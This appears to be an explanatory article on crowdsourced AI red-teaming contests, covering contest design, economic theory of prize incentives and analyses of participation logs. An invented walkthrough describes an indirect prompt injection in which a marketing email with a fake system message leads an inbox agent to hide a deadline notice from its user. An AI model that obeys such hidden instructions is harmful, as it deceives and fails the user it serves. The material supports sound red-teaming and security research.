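# Participant engagement and coverage in crowdsourced red-teaming challenges

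## How a crowdsourced red-teaming challenge works

A crowdsourced red-teaming challenge is a time-limited event in which outside participants try to make AI models break stated rules, usually for prizes or a place on a public ranking. The organiser provides the models, the list of forbidden acts and the judges, and the participants supply the attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes the case for such contests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In its view, a fixed set of test attacks becomes outdated because developers harden their models against known attacks, while real attackers keep looking for new ones and fit them to the target.

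*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) reports that by the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. Computer security later adopted the term. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) divides AI red-teaming into four steps: organise a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that developers can fix the problems. Some security professionals dislike applying the term to AI, because a traditional red team examines a whole organisation, including its people and procedures. Contests use the term in a narrower sense, for attacking a model through the text one sends it. At the 2024 DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference, researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security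 and Emerging Technology found that most people meant only this by "AI red-teaming" (CSET, 2024).

### How a challenge differs from other testing

Companies also hire experts. They pick these testers for knowledge of a field such as medicine or national security, and Feffer and colleagues found that the experts worked with few limits on time or computing power, sometimes on versions of a model without its safety guardrails. Paid crowdwork is closer to a contest, since the testers are ordinary people in large numbers, but they come from a crowdworking platform and earn a wage. One such exercise, on an early Anthropic model, produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. An hourly wage does not depend on how many attacks succeed, whereas a contest prize usually does, so findings about crowdworkers' effort may not carry over to contests. (Feffer and colleagues put crowdworkers and attendees of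 live events in one category, which hides this difference.)

A standing bug bounty pays outsiders for individual reports of flaws and has no closing date. OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems in March 2026. Its staff assess each report, a hijacking of an AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify, and general bypasses of content rules earn nothing. A separate private programme on biological risks, which OpenAI made permanent in July 2026, accepts applicants on a rolling basis, requires secrecy and pays $50,000 for a single method that defeats its whole set of test questions. Organisers use the labels loosely, so the closing date is a better guide to the type of programme than the name. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a co-sponsor of a three-week contest, calls that contest a bug bounty, while LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, the announcement of an open-ended jailbreaking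 game, says the game is not a bug bounty.

### One participant's route through a contest

The terms are easiest to learn by following one person, Mara. She and her contest are invented, but the rules are based on those of Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that has run several of the largest online contests.

Gray Swan admits only adults, allows one account per person and excludes five countries. Someone who signs up is a registrant, and becomes a participant with their first attack on a model. Attrition is the loss of people between sign-up, first attempt and the end of the contest, and it includes registrants who never return after signing up.

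Mara then chooses a behaviour, meaning a specific forbidden act that participants try to get a model to perform. Hers is a scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent (a model that can use tools, such as an email account, on someone's behalf) is searching an inbox for urgent messages, and Mara controls the text of one marketing email there. She must get the agent to mark an important deadline notice as read and leave it out of its summary, without the user noticing anything odd. Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is called indirect prompt injection. She also picks a model from a list of false names. In the real contest, the organisers shuffled those names for each participant so that people would not all choose a famous brand or the first model listed.

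Mara's first message to the agent is an attempt, which Gray Swan's platform calls a chat. Her technique, the general method behind the attempt, is a fake system message, which is text that imitates an order from the system's operator. The agent ignores it, and no judge has seen the exchange. Mara changes her wording and tries again, as often as she likes. On the sixth attempt the agent seems to comply, and she sends the exchange for judging, which makes it a submission.

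Two automated judges evaluate Mara's submission. A program checks whether the agent took the forbidden action, and a language model scores the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with a pass mark of 7. Her submission passes the first check but fails the second because the agent's summary mentioned a strange instruction in the email. She thinks the score is harsh and appeals to human judges. In some contests, such as the small 2025 event covered by Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* rules, they answer appeals only after the contest closes. Meanwhile, she rewrites the attack, and a later submission passes both checks. This counts as a break, and she moves up the leaderboard.

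Suppose Mara finishes with 40 attempts, 10 submissions and 2 breaks. Her attack success rate, breaks divided by attempts, is 5%. Dividing by submissions instead gives 20%. The difference was also about fourfold in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, where 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks. Breaks were 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

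### What the organiser decides

Nearly everything Mara experienced was a design choice, including the length of the contest. Organisers have given people anything from 50 minutes to a month. In a long contest, they can also hold back some behaviours or models and release them part-way through in batches called waves. Gray Swan promised a new wave every Saturday in the rules of its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a month-long contest in 2025, partly to give latecomers a chance of winning.

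Feedback can come within seconds from an automated judge or much later from a person. At Generative Red Team 2, the 2024 event at DEF CON, human judges read every report. Rewards vary even more. The 2025 contest awarded most of its money by number of breaks, with smaller sums for speed and for newcomers. The small DEF CON event gave its four $250 prizes to attacks that the judges found elegant, persuasive, wild or short. Between the big contests, Gray Swan runs a weekly practice arena with no closing date. According to Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, people there collect points and keep up streaks of weekly participation.

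Gray Swan's participants must send every message by hand and may not share successful attacks until 30 days after the contest ends. This secrecy keeps the ranking fair, but it also prevents participants from seeing which techniques others have already exhausted, so many people may spend their time rediscovering the same one.

Most online arenas accept nearly any adult, but organisers who want to test for particular harms may recruit particular people. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, did this in November and December 2024, when over 350 participants from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages (Singapore AISI, *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2025). Access is most restricted in private arenas, such as those Gray Swan runs for AI companies, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements.

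### From a conference hall to online arenas

The first large public contest was the Generative Red Team Challenge, held at DEF CON 31 in Las Vegas in August 2023 and now usually called Generative Red Team 1, or GRT1. The non-profit groups AI Village and SeedAI organised it with Humane Intelligence. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House science office, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind of the leading companies' language models. About 2,500 people queued on the opening day.

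Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible. The tasks came in random order and ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to contradict itself. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, adds that independent judges awarded points and that the three top scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500. The organisers also brought in 220 community college students and others from groups that rarely get to test new technology early.

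Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight models, an average of nearly eight conversations per person. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702. These counts come from the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. The graders therefore accepted 42% of submissions (the slides print 45.39%, which doesn't match their totals), or about 15% of all conversations.

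Participants spread their conversations unevenly across the 21 tasks. An equal split would have given each task about 830 conversations, but the credit card task drew 2,350 and a task called "overcorrection" drew 191. Five tasks took 44% of all conversations. The tasks were listed in random order, so position on the list is unlikely to explain this. A more plausible reason is that a credit card number is an obvious target and leaves no doubt about success. The overcorrection task asked people to show that a model treated a majority and a minority group inconsistently, which takes at least two replies and some argument. One task asked participants to repeat a known attack and drew 643 conversations. Another asked for a harmful reply without any technique on the organisers' handout and drew 678, so requiring a new technique did not visibly discourage participants, at least in a session of under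 an hour.

The organisers published a transparency report in 2024. According to its summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies were asking for role-play or a story and speaking with authority on a subject, which were hard to tell from ordinary use. The organisers also acknowledged that some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied full products with extra layers of protection, and that the released conversations did not identify the company. A successful GRT1 attack could therefore have been a difficult achievement or an easy one against a weakly protected model.

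After 2023 the big contests moved online, and their targets later shifted from chatbots to agents. Gray Swan (2024) opened its arena in September 2024 with a contest against chatbots. By March 2025 its participants were attacking agents, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports what they did. The indirect prompt injection contest in which Mara found her inbox scenario followed in late 2025, with further rounds through August 2026. IPI Black began in October 2026, and Kahn (2026) describes it as the company's largest contest in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

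| Contest | When | Participants | Attempts | Targets | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Red Team 1 | August 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 | 8 chat models | 3 graphics cards |
| Gray Swan's first contest | September–October 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | 25 chat models | $40,000 |
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | agents on 22 models | $171,800 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first round | late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | agents on 13 models | $40,000 |
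| IPI Black | October–November 2026 | not reported | not reported | agents as companies deploy them | $300,000 |

The attempts column counts different units. An attempt at GRT1 was a conversation, averaging 9.4 messages, while an attempt in the late-2025 contest was a single attack and the agent's response. Even so, effort per participant differed greatly, from about eight attempts at GRT1 to roughly 900 in the month-long 2025 contest.

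Attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to do it has shrunk. The company's community still numbers about 15,000, but Fredrikson said that without constant work "it definitely would be shrinking." The 15,000 figure counts people in a chat channel, many of whom may never attack anything, and Fredrikson was promoting a relaunch at the time. Still, this is an unusual admission for a chief executive, and it suggests that organisers worry about losing participants.

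### Engagement and coverage

An organiser wants both engagement and coverage from the crowd. Engagement is whether participants start, how much they attempt and how long they continue. Coverage is the share of a stated set of behaviours, techniques or harms that the contest has tested. More attempts give more chances to find something new, but a contest can have very high engagement and very low coverage.

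In a hypothetical contest with 20 behaviours and 10 techniques recognised by the organisers, one participant finds a role-play template that works. Soon there are 1,000 breaks on the leaderboard, all using that template with a few words changed and all against the same two behaviours. The contest scores highly on any measure of activity, but its successful attacks cover only 10% of the techniques and 10% of the behaviours. The developer would learn far more from 60 breaks that used eight techniques against 15 behaviours, even though they would look less impressive on the leaderboard.

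Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks in their data for near-copies. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one participant, who had placed each request in the same story about a simulated environment. These attacks covered 21 of the 41 behaviours and worked on nine models, but they represented only one technique. A coverage figure therefore means little unless readers know what it is a share of.

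Scoring rules can unintentionally widen the gap between engagement and coverage. In the 2025 agent contest, participants earned credit only once for breaking a given behaviour on a given model. This discouraged plain repetition, but participants could still earn full credit by reusing one template on other combinations of behaviour and model. With 44 behaviours and 22 models, there were up to 968 combinations. Time limits have a similar effect. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under time limits tended to stay with risks where success came easily, so harder ones may have gone untested.

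Concentration of effort is the degree to which a few participants produce most of the attempts or breaks. When it is high, the contest's coverage depends heavily on what those few people know. Unseen types are kinds of successful attack that exist but that nobody in the contest has found. Because they don't appear in the log, an organiser can only estimate how many there are.

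## What contest theory predicts about effort

An organiser has to announce the prizes before knowing how much testing they will attract. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1960s, mostly for lobbying, promotions and research prizes. Their models relate effort to the size of the prize, the number of entrants and the differences in skill between them. Several of the models' assumptions fail in AI red-teaming, but they still provide a baseline. If participants work much harder than the theory predicts, they probably have reasons other than the money.

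### The Tullock contest

The standard model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, as in a raffle where people can buy as many tickets as they like. Someone who holds 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance of winning, and the losers don't get their money back.

A raffle is a reasonable first approximation to trying out attacks. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) describes "trial-and-error projects", in which people run experiments without knowing which will work and then submit their best result. If every experiment is equally promising, each is equally likely to produce the contest's best result. Someone who ran 30 of 100 experiments therefore has a 30% chance of winning.

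Suppose that n equally skilled entrants compete for one prize worth V. Effort is measured in dollars and includes the value of people's time. If one entrant puts in x and all the others together put in Y, that entrant's expected profit is

V·x/(x + Y) − x.

One more dollar of effort raises the expected winnings by V·Y/(x + Y)². The entrant should keep adding effort until this gain falls to one dollar, so

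V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

Because the entrants are alike, they all choose the same x. Then Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Rearranging gives

x = V(n − 1)/n².

This is an equilibrium, meaning that no entrant can do better by changing their own effort while the others keep theirs fixed. Corchón's survey of the field, *The theory of contests*, proves that this equilibrium is unique.

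The first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had $40,000 in prize money and 464 participants. If the money had been a single prize, each participant would have put in about $86 of effort, for a total of about $39,914. With only 10 entrants, each would have put in $3,600, for a total of $36,000. Total effort is V(n − 1)/n, where V is the prize and n is the number of entrants, so it approaches V as the field grows. Multiplying the field by 46 therefore gives the organiser only 11% more effort in total. Each entrant's expected profit falls from $400 in the small field to 19 cents in the large one.

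Total effort stays near V only under two further assumptions. The first is that effort counts fully towards winning. Corchón also covers a version in which a parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much effort matters compared with luck, and equilibrium effort is multiplied by that parameter. If it were 0.5, perhaps because the judges were erratic, the 464 entrants would put in $43 each. The second assumption is that every hour costs a participant the same. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) works through a case in which costs rise with the square of effort, so each hour is more tiring than the one before. Total effort costs are then less than total prize money when prizes are small, and more when they are large.

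### Unequal skill and the discouragement effect

Real participants differ a great deal in skill. To include this, let effort be a number of equally good attempts, and let each attempt cost the first entrant c1 and the second entrant c2. A novice has a higher cost because it takes them longer to write an attack of the same quality. Each entrant again adds effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost:

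V·x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1 and V·x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2.

Dividing one equation by the other gives x1/x2 = c2/c1. Substituting this back gives

x1 = V·c2/(c1 + c2)² and x2 = V·c1/(c1 + c2)².

If two entrants compete for a prize of 100 and both have a cost of 1, each makes 25 units of effort. If the second entrant's cost rises to 4, the first entrant's effort falls to 16 and the second's falls to 4. Total effort drops from 50 to 20, although the prize and the stronger entrant's skill are unchanged.

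This is the discouragement effect. The weaker entrant cuts back because making 25 units of effort would now cost them the whole value of the prize. The stronger entrant then has less reason to work hard. Against a rival making 4 units, going from 16 units to 25 would raise the stronger entrant's chance of winning from 80% to 86%. The extra 9 units would cost 9 and add only about 6 to the expected winnings.

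In a two-person contest, the weaker entrant always makes some effort, but Corchón shows that in larger fields, entrants with high enough costs do best to make none. Under his condition, a newcomer facing two experts with a cost of 1 each should stay out once the newcomer's own cost reaches 2. Against ten such experts, a cost disadvantage of about 11% is enough to keep the newcomer out. On this account, a contest could lose most of its registrants before their first attempt even if nothing is wrong with the platform or the rules.

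The effect also arises during a contest, as one side pulls ahead. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyses contests decided over a series of battles, such as a best-of-five match, and proves that expected total effort is always below the value of the prize. The upper limit on effort is lower when the contest can end after fewer battles. This strengthens the case for waves, because if one participant's good first week could settle the ranking, the others have little reason to return.

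### Why a larger field can still help

Terwiesch and Xu argue that the right number of entrants depends on what the organiser wants. A sales manager running a contest among staff cares about everyone's sales, while a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones than 101 good ones. Terwiesch and Xu therefore disagree with earlier economists, who recommended small fields for research tournaments, in some cases with as few as two entrants, because more entrants could mean less effort from each.

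In one contest model, if only the best result matters, open entry is provably the best policy for trial-and-error projects and for "ideation projects", where nobody can predict the judge's taste. For "expertise-based projects", where results depend on what people already know, open entry is best if knowledge varies enough between people relative to the return on effort. If the organiser cares only about the average result, open entry is not the best policy for any of the three.

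The size of the benefit depends on which kind of project red-teaming most resembles. In pure trial and error, the results depend on the total number of experiments and not on who runs them, so 464 entrants are better than 10 only because they make slightly more effort in total. The case for a crowd is much stronger if attacks depend on knowledge that few people have, such as an uncommon language or familiarity with a particular software tool. If each participant has a 1% chance of knowing about a certain weakness, the chance that at least one of them knows about it is under 10% with 10 participants and about 99% with 464.

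That calculation treats participants as independent of each other. If they all learned their methods from the same online guide, the hundredth person adds almost nothing. Terwiesch and Xu also measure results on a single scale, whereas coverage depends on how different the results are. Protopappas and Rietzke (2025), in *Incentivizing variety in innovation contests with specialized suppliers*, study a buyer who wants variety and find that a fixed prize gives the best possible outcome if and only if the suppliers' specialities are far enough apart and no supplier has a built-in advantage. An organiser who wants broad coverage therefore has reason to recruit people with different backgrounds, because a larger prize may only attract more people of the same kind.

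### Interim feedback

In the models discussed so far, entrants choose their effort without knowing how they are doing. Most online contests show a leaderboard, and theorists have studied when an organiser should reveal such information. Yildirim (2005), in *Contests with multiple rounds*, examined whether contestants would want to reveal their interim performance. Later work mostly gives this choice to the organiser.

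*Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010) models two equally able people who compete over two stages, where each person's score is their effort plus luck. The organiser sees the gap after the first stage and can announce it or keep it secret. If the gap is announced, and luck usually produces small differences, second-stage effort is highest when the scores are level and falls as the gap grows. The leader and the follower cut back by the same amount, because extra effort matters only if it changes who wins, and this is equally unlikely for both.

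A leaderboard raises effort in close contests and lowers it in one-sided ones. Whether it raises effort on average depends on how quickly people tire. Contestants work until the cost of another hour equals its value. Suppose another hour is worth $4 to each contestant when scores are close and nothing when they are far apart, and both situations are equally likely. Without a leaderboard, contestants know only the average value, $2, so they work until another hour costs them $2.

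- If that cost in dollars equals the hours already worked, feedback leads to either 4 hours or 0, an average of 2. Without feedback, everyone works 2 hours, so feedback makes no difference.
- If the cost is the square of the hours worked, feedback leads to 2 hours or 0, an average of 1. Without feedback, everyone works about 1.4 hours.
- If the cost is the square root of the hours worked, feedback leads to 16 hours or 0, an average of 8. Without feedback, everyone works 4 hours.

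Put simply, Aoyagi's main result is that hiding the standings is best for effort when tiredness accelerates, and fully disclosing them is best when it levels off. Tiredness probably accelerates when people type attacks by hand late into the evening, which would favour hiding the standings, but theory alone can't settle this.

Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, adds uncertainty about ability. Contestants don't know how good they are, and effort achieves more for able people. Contestants try less hard when a large gap becomes public, which Ederer calls the evaluation effect. Feedback also has a motivation effect, because people infer from a good score that their effort is productive and from a bad score that it isn't. Able contestants then work more and less able ones work less, and this sorting raises expected output in the second stage. People also work harder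 before the announcement, hoping that a strong early score will convince their rivals that catching up is impossible. An organiser who publishes standings therefore has to weigh these gains against the evaluation effect. The sorting may hurt coverage even when it raises output, since the people who leave may know about attacks that the leaders don't.

Neither of these models includes feedback that helps people improve their work. *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross, 2017) models this for logo-design contests, where entrants can submit a second design by adjusting their first or starting again. Ratings improve quality because entrants keep good designs and replace bad ones, whereas without ratings everyone starts again, including those who already had a good design. Entrants who see from their ratings that they are far behind also drop out, and many strong rivals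 can discourage even the best entrants. In red-teaming, a participant who learns that an attack worked likewise has good reason to keep adjusting it, so quick verdicts could produce more breaks but fewer techniques.

News of a rival's success can also encourage people. Gross cites Choi's 1991 model of patent races, in which competitors learn from a rival's progress that they are behind, which discourages them, but also that the problem is easier than they thought. A notice that someone has broken a behaviour many considered impossible could have both effects.

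The organiser must also decide who sees the feedback. *Sourcing innovation* (Mihm and Schlapp, 2015 working paper; published 2019) compares no feedback, public feedback and private feedback seen only by its recipient. Giving no feedback or making it public is generally better than giving it privately. Private feedback is best when the organiser cares only about the top result and outcomes are very uncertain, which fairly describes a search for rare, serious flaws. Feedback has no effect unless the organiser credibly commits in advance to telling the truth, because contestants would otherwise suspect that it was only meant to make them work harder.

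The timing of a progress report seems to matter less than the decision to release one. According to *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, the date of a single report affects how much the report changes total effort, but not whether effort rises or falls. The effect is greatest sometime after the halfway point, which would be the third or fourth week of a four-week contest.

### Dividing the prize money

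A single top prize gives the strongest incentive when entrants are equally able and don't mind risk. Terwiesch and Xu prove this for trial-and-error and ideation projects by comparing one prize with two. In a simple case, two equal entrants competing for a single prize of 100 each put in 25 units of effort. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, they are competing only for the difference of 20, and each puts in 5 units.

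The argument weakens when ability varies. People who know they cannot come first may still compete for tenth place, and Terwiesch and Xu find that several prizes can be better than one in expertise-based projects. Prizes reserved for newcomers, as in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, remove experts from part of the competition. Organisers can also divide the money over time. *Best-of-Three Contests* found that prizes for winning individual rounds raised effort in laboratory contests. A prize for each wave might do the same, though that experiment did not involve AI.

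Organizers can pay per break in two ways. If participants split a fixed pot in proportion to their breaks, the mathematics is the same as in a Tullock contest, with each person's share of the pot replacing their chance of winning. Effort per person still falls as the field grows, and weaker entrants are still discouraged. A fixed fee for each break removes both problems, because nobody's fee depends on the other participants. In the late-2025 contest, 3.2% of attempts became breaks, so a $5 fee would have made an average attempt worth 16 cents. Participants would continue as long as they valued the time and trouble of an attempt at less than that.

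Paying a flat fee per break leaves the organiser's total bill unknown in advance and draws people towards easy targets. At $5 per break, an attempt on a behaviour with a 10% success rate is worth 50 cents on average, while one with a 0.5% success rate is worth 2.5 cents. A fee that rose with difficulty would correct this. Terwiesch and Xu study a related scheme in which the winner receives a share of the value of their solution. This scheme outperforms a fixed prize in trial-and-error and ideation projects, but its advantage shrinks as the number of entrants grows.

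A first-break bonus pays only the first person to break a particular behaviour. It turns one large contest into many small ones and gives people a reason to move on once someone has claimed a bonus. In the simple Tullock model, total effort on each behaviour would approach the size of its bonus, so an organiser could direct attention to neglected behaviours by raising their bonuses. But this scheme also creates races. Aoyagi describes earlier work on races in which competitors stop trying as soon as one has a small lead. If people believe a well-known expert is already working on a behaviour, they may leave it alone, and if the expert fails, it stays untested.

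### Where red-teaming departs from the theory

Money alone does not easily explain the effort in existing contests. The late-2025 contest had $40,000 in prizes and 271,588 attempts, or about 15 cents per attempt. If participants made one attempt a minute, they earned less than $9 an hour on average. Money doesn't easily explain the number of entrants either. In the Tullock model, people should stop entering once the expected profit, V/n², falls below what they could gain by doing something else. If joining meant giving up just $10, a $40,000 prize would attract about 63 people, but the contest had 464.

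One explanation is that people enjoy the work. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024), a guide for organisers of data-science competitions, lists learning, the spirit of a game, visibility and job prospects as motivations alongside prizes. In the model, enjoyment acts like a lower cost per attempt. If it offsets three-quarters of everyone's cost, everyone makes four times as many attempts. If only some people enjoy the work, they become the low-cost entrants who discourage everyone else, and a few of them could drive out people who came for the money. Someone who enjoys the work enough to do it for nothing has no reason to stop when they can't win the prize.

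Overconfidence may also affect who enters and how hard they work. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows that people who overestimate the effect of their own effort are more likely to enter. Their effort also rises if their overconfidence is low relative to the number of players, so mild overconfidence would make people work harder in a contest with hundreds of entrants. *Best-of-Three Contests* reports more effort than the theory predicts, with large differences between people.

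Copying is a more serious problem for the theory. Terwiesch and Xu assume that trial-and-error participants learn nothing between experiments, but red-teamers learn from every refusal, and from each other where the rules allow it. If participants can copy a successful attack, part of the reward for discovering it goes to others, which gives people a reason to wait. Copying also makes attempts more alike, which removes much of the benefit of having many participants. A ban on sharing protects the reward for discovery, but participants can still reuse their own templates, so someone may spend days on a first break and then produce 20 more in an afternoon.

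Participants can also win repeatedly, while the basic model has one winner. Repeated wins reduce discouragement when the fee per break is fixed, since someone in 200th place earns as much for their next break as the leader does. They help much less when the money comes from a shared pot or depends on final rank. A Tullock contest always has a winner, but in a red-teaming challenge it is possible that nobody elicits a given behaviour. A participant who has failed 50 times cannot tell whether the behaviour is nearly impossible to elicit or they are using the wrong technique, and they may give up in either case.

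### Predictions to test

With these corrections, the theory leads to several predictions that contest logs or experiments could contradict:

1. For the same total prize money, a larger field produces fewer attempts per person and only slightly more in total. If attempts per person stay the same, the prize is not the main motive.
2. Participants with close rivals on the leaderboard increase their effort, while those far ahead or far behind reduce it.
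3. Newcomers leave sooner when they compete with experts than when they compete with each other for the same prize.
4. Verdicts on a participant's own attempts improve their later attempts, but they also make those attempts more alike. Showing only the rankings changes who continues without improving anyone's technique.
5. The number of rivals reduces effort when participants share a fixed pot and has little effect when they earn a fixed fee per break.
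6. First-break bonuses move attempts towards unbroken behaviours, and flat fees move them towards easy ones.

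## Contest logs: who keeps attacking, and when

Contest platforms record who did what and when, so their logs can be used to test some of these predictions. But the logs don't show why somebody stopped, and contests differ in so many ways that comparing two of them rarely isolates a cause. Published summaries also tend to leave out the people an organiser most needs to understand, those who tried for a while and gave up.

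### From sign-up to the final task

In September 2025 the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day "capture the flag" contest with 11 tasks, in which participants proved they had solved a task by submitting a secret string. Most tasks involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected data. Of the 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all 11 (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, 2025).

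Of the people who solved at least one task, more than half solved at least ten. Nearly all (213) solved the introductory task, 133 solved the hardest of the ordinary tasks, and 74 solved the final one, a multi-step attack on a system that contained private performance reviews.

The median time to a first solve was 13.6 hours from the opening of the contest and 0.32 hours, or about 19 minutes, from the moment a person first launched a task. Most of the difference is time before people showed up. Of the 217 people, 68 got their first solve more than a day after the contest opened, but only 11 took more than a day after launching a task. Bozdemir and colleagues at one point interpret the late group as newcomers still learning the skill, but their measure from first launch suggests that most of these people just arrived late. Organisers who want more of them need to give latecomers a reason to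 join, and making the tasks easier would do little.

Solving was fastest in the first 48 hours and then levelled off. This need not mean that people lost interest, because each person could solve each task only once. The count for the introductory task therefore had almost no room to rise after the first rush. Someone who finished all 11 tasks on the third day would have no later solves on record, just like someone who quit in frustration.

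All 124 people with ten or more solves tried the final task, compared with 46 of the other 93. This is weak evidence of persistence, because the way the groups are defined almost guarantees the result. Of the 124, 73 had solved the final task, so they had tried it, and the other 51 had solved all ten of the other tasks, so they had nothing else left to do. The 46 are more interesting because they still had easier tasks to solve when they tried the hardest one, which only one of them solved.

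### The people who tried and failed

Bozdemir and colleagues call a person "active" only if they solved something, so they group someone who spent six evenings failing with someone who signed up and never came back.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many people tried but solved nothing. The platform recorded 2,116 launches and 1,772 solves. If every solve had its own launch, 344 launches ended without a solve. At least 96 of those came from people who had solved something else but failed on the final task. That leaves at most 248 launches for the 287 registrants who solved nothing, so at least 39 of them never launched a task, and between 0 and 248 tried and failed. The total number of participants could be anywhere from 217 to 465.

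This uncertainty affects every measure of retention. The 72 people who finished all the tasks are 33% of 217 but only 15% of 465. The average of 9.7 launches per active person divides everybody's launches by the number of solvers, and would be 4.6 with 465 participants. The 19-minute median time to first solve covers only people who solved a task. If there were 465 participants, fewer than half of them did, and the full group would have no median.

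Other programmes suggest that the hidden group is large. Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode, counts everyone who made an attempt. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41.1% of Crucible's 1,674 users never solved any of its 30 challenges. If the same share of participants failed in the HackerOne contest, it had about 370 participants, and 20% of them finished. In Adversarial Nibbler, a contest on image generators, 214 people tested prompts but only 88 submitted anything, so a count of submitters would have missed more than half of the participants.

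### A small core makes most of the attempts

The first round of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the late-2025 contest with 464 participants, gives a better picture of unsuccessful effort because Dziemian and colleagues counted everyone who attacked a model. The round began with a trial wave of four behaviours, and two main waves over the following two weeks added 37 more.

The 50 busiest participants, about 11% of the total, made roughly 88% of the 271,588 attempts. They averaged about 4,800 attempts each, or nearly 230 a day for three weeks, although the organiser requires participants to send every message by hand. The other 414 participants averaged about 79 attempts each, and together made about as many as seven average members of the top 50.

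Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results, but their figures fit just as well with those people simply making more attempts. The top 50 participants made about 88% of the submissions and 88% of the breaks. If the same 50 people led both counts, their attack success rate was about 3.2%, the same as everyone else's. The people with the most breaks may still have been more skilled. They may not be the people who made the most attempts, or they may have picked harder targets, which would have lowered their success rate.

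Participants were spread more evenly across the models. Most of the 13 models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, so the average participant tried about four. The shuffled false names probably helped. But anyone who made a single attempt counts as an attacker, so models with similar numbers of attackers can receive different amounts of effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model to break, received 19,600 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest, received 12,000. One possible reason is that people kept attacking the models they were succeeding against, since they could tell how easy a model was to break even though the false name hid its brand.

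Most participants may also attempt only a small part of a contest. In the contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), teams sent emails designed to make an AI email assistant take an action its user hadn't requested. The main phase had 40 tasks at four levels, which differed mainly in how the assistant found and read the attacker's email. Only 62 of the 292 teams tried at least one task at every level.

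### A steady break rate is not steady discovery

For each model in the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of breaks against the running total of attempts. The curves are nearly straight, so the thousandth attempt and the ten-thousandth were about equally likely to succeed. This steady success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the crowd was still finding new weaknesses at the end.

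Breaks can continue at a steady rate without anyone finding a new technique, because a break counts whether or not its technique is new. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a week on one model and 30 succeed each week. The first week's breaks might come from ten different techniques, while the second week's might all come from one participant applying a template that already works to 30 behaviours. Both weeks add 30 breaks, but the second adds no new technique. The Arena's count excludes repeats only if the text, the model and the behaviour are all identical, so changing one word is enough to make an attack count again.

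A straight line can also come from changes that cancel out. As casual participants leave, the people still attacking have had more practice, which should raise the success rate. But they also run out of easy targets, which should lower it until a new wave brings more.

Changes in the curves' slope are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and SecAlign (a model Meta trained to resist this kind of attack) all had steeper stretches between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective approach and were reapplying it. On Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, sharp rises coincided with the discovery of templates that worked on many targets. Even in these cases, the discovery is a single point on the curve, and the steep stretch after it is reuse. Flat stretches also need careful interpretation, since SecAlign's curve levelled off mid-contest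 because the model was temporarily unavailable.

An organiser who wants to track discovery should instead plot the number of new combinations of technique and behaviour. That curve would flatten when participants stopped finding anything new, even if they were still producing breaks.

### Attempts per person

Average effort differs widely between contests. Pangea, an AI security company, ran a month-long challenge in March 2025 with three virtual rooms of increasing difficulty. It drew more than 800 participants and nearly 330,000 attempts, according to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Participants made far fewer attempts on average in King Arthur, a game in which people bought credits to send prompts to an AI agent that held a pot of cryptocurrency. Stormrae (2026), the company that ran it, announced 14,959 participants, 64,526 prompts and five winners.

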